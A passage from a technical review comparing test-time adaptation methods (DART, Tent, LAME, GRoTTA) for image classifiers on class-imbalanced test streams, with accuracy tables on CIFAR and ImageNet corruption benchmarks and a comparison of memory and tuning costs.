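| LAME | 85.2% | 80.4% | 70.6% |
| New statistics and DART | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Tent | 86.3% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Tent and DART | 86.5% | 86.7% | 88.2% |

LAME scores the same as new statistics on equal classes, so Jang and Chung presumably ran it on top of them. If so, adding an output correction to an adapted model isn't always enough, because at a ratio of 100 the pair did slightly worse than the unadapted network. DART added 18.1 points to the new statistics, and Tent's weight updates added another 3.1. With only the vector b, accuracy was 80.7%, so a correction of the same form as prior correction accounted for about three quarters of DART's gain. The comparison doesn't include DART with the original statistics, which would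 show the effect of output adjustment alone.

DART helps less when combined with a method that already handles class imbalance. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it added 17.8 points to Tent's accuracy but only 2.4 to that of NOTE, which trains on a memory balanced by predicted class. On PACS, where class shares differ naturally between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DART raised Tent's accuracy from 76.8% to 81.6%.

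When there are many classes, Jang and Chung use a variant that adjusts the predictions only if it judges the class imbalance to be severe. They tested it with new batch statistics on streams where one class is very common at any given time.

| Dataset | Share of the most common class | Unadapted | New statistics | With DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 1% (equal classes) | 41.5% | 59.8% | 59.7% |
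| CIFAR-100-C | 83% | 41.4% | 18.8% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.1% (equal classes) | 18.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 83% | 18.0% | 8.4% | 11.5% |

On the uneven ImageNet-C stream, DART recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the unadapted model was still more accurate. Jang and Chung attribute the smaller gains on large datasets partly to the difficulty of preparing for so many possible class distributions.

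Park and colleagues' label shift adapter also learns its correction in advance, but it uses the estimated class shares to adjust the last layer and the features entering it. It is mainly meant for models trained on uneven classes. These models' predictions favour the classes that were common in training, and entropy minimisation reinforces that bias. When Jang and Chung made DART produce this kind of adjustment instead of W and b, its accuracy at a ratio of 100 fell from 85.1% to 82.3%.

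### What the combinations cost

| Method | Needed before deployment | Kept during use | Extra choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-adjusted entropy | Only the model | One estimated share per class | Strength τ, averaging rate, warm-up |
| GRoTTA | Only the model | Up to 1,024 images, running statistics, three versions of the trained weights | Memory size, number of neighbours, averaging rates, loss weights |
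| DART | Labelled training data | A small correction network | Range of class shares to train on, strength of the penalty |

Storing 1,024 uncompressed ImageNet-sized images takes about 150 MB, which is small for a graphics card but may matter on a cheap camera. Marsden and colleagues also note that storing test images can raise privacy concerns. GRoTTA's three versions of the weights take little extra memory because they differ only in the normalisation layers, but running each version adds computation.

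DART's matrix has 100 entries for ten classes and a million for 1,000 classes. With a hidden layer of 1,000 units, the size Jang and Chung use, producing the larger matrix would take about a billion weights, far more than a ResNet-50 has.

Some settings also depend on the stream. Weerasinghe and colleagues wait 100 steps before using the estimated shares with vision transformers, because wrong early estimates can cause collapse. They wait 300 steps in tests where more than a tenth of the classes appear, but that information might not be available in deployment. GRoTTA used the same settings on all its datasets, but its outputs nearly collapsed when Li and colleagues reduced the number of neighbours from five to one. DART did better on CIFAR-10-C when it trained on class shares like those in the test, reaching 87.3% instead of 85.1% at an imbalance ratio of 100, but this version did much worse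 on streams with more varied and severe imbalance.

All three methods use the model's own predictions to choose a correction, so none is reliable when almost all of those predictions are wrong. GRoTTA's error on images with Gaussian noise was 99.0% in its most uneven ImageNet-C stream, compared with 94.6% for the unadapted model and 93.6% for LAME.
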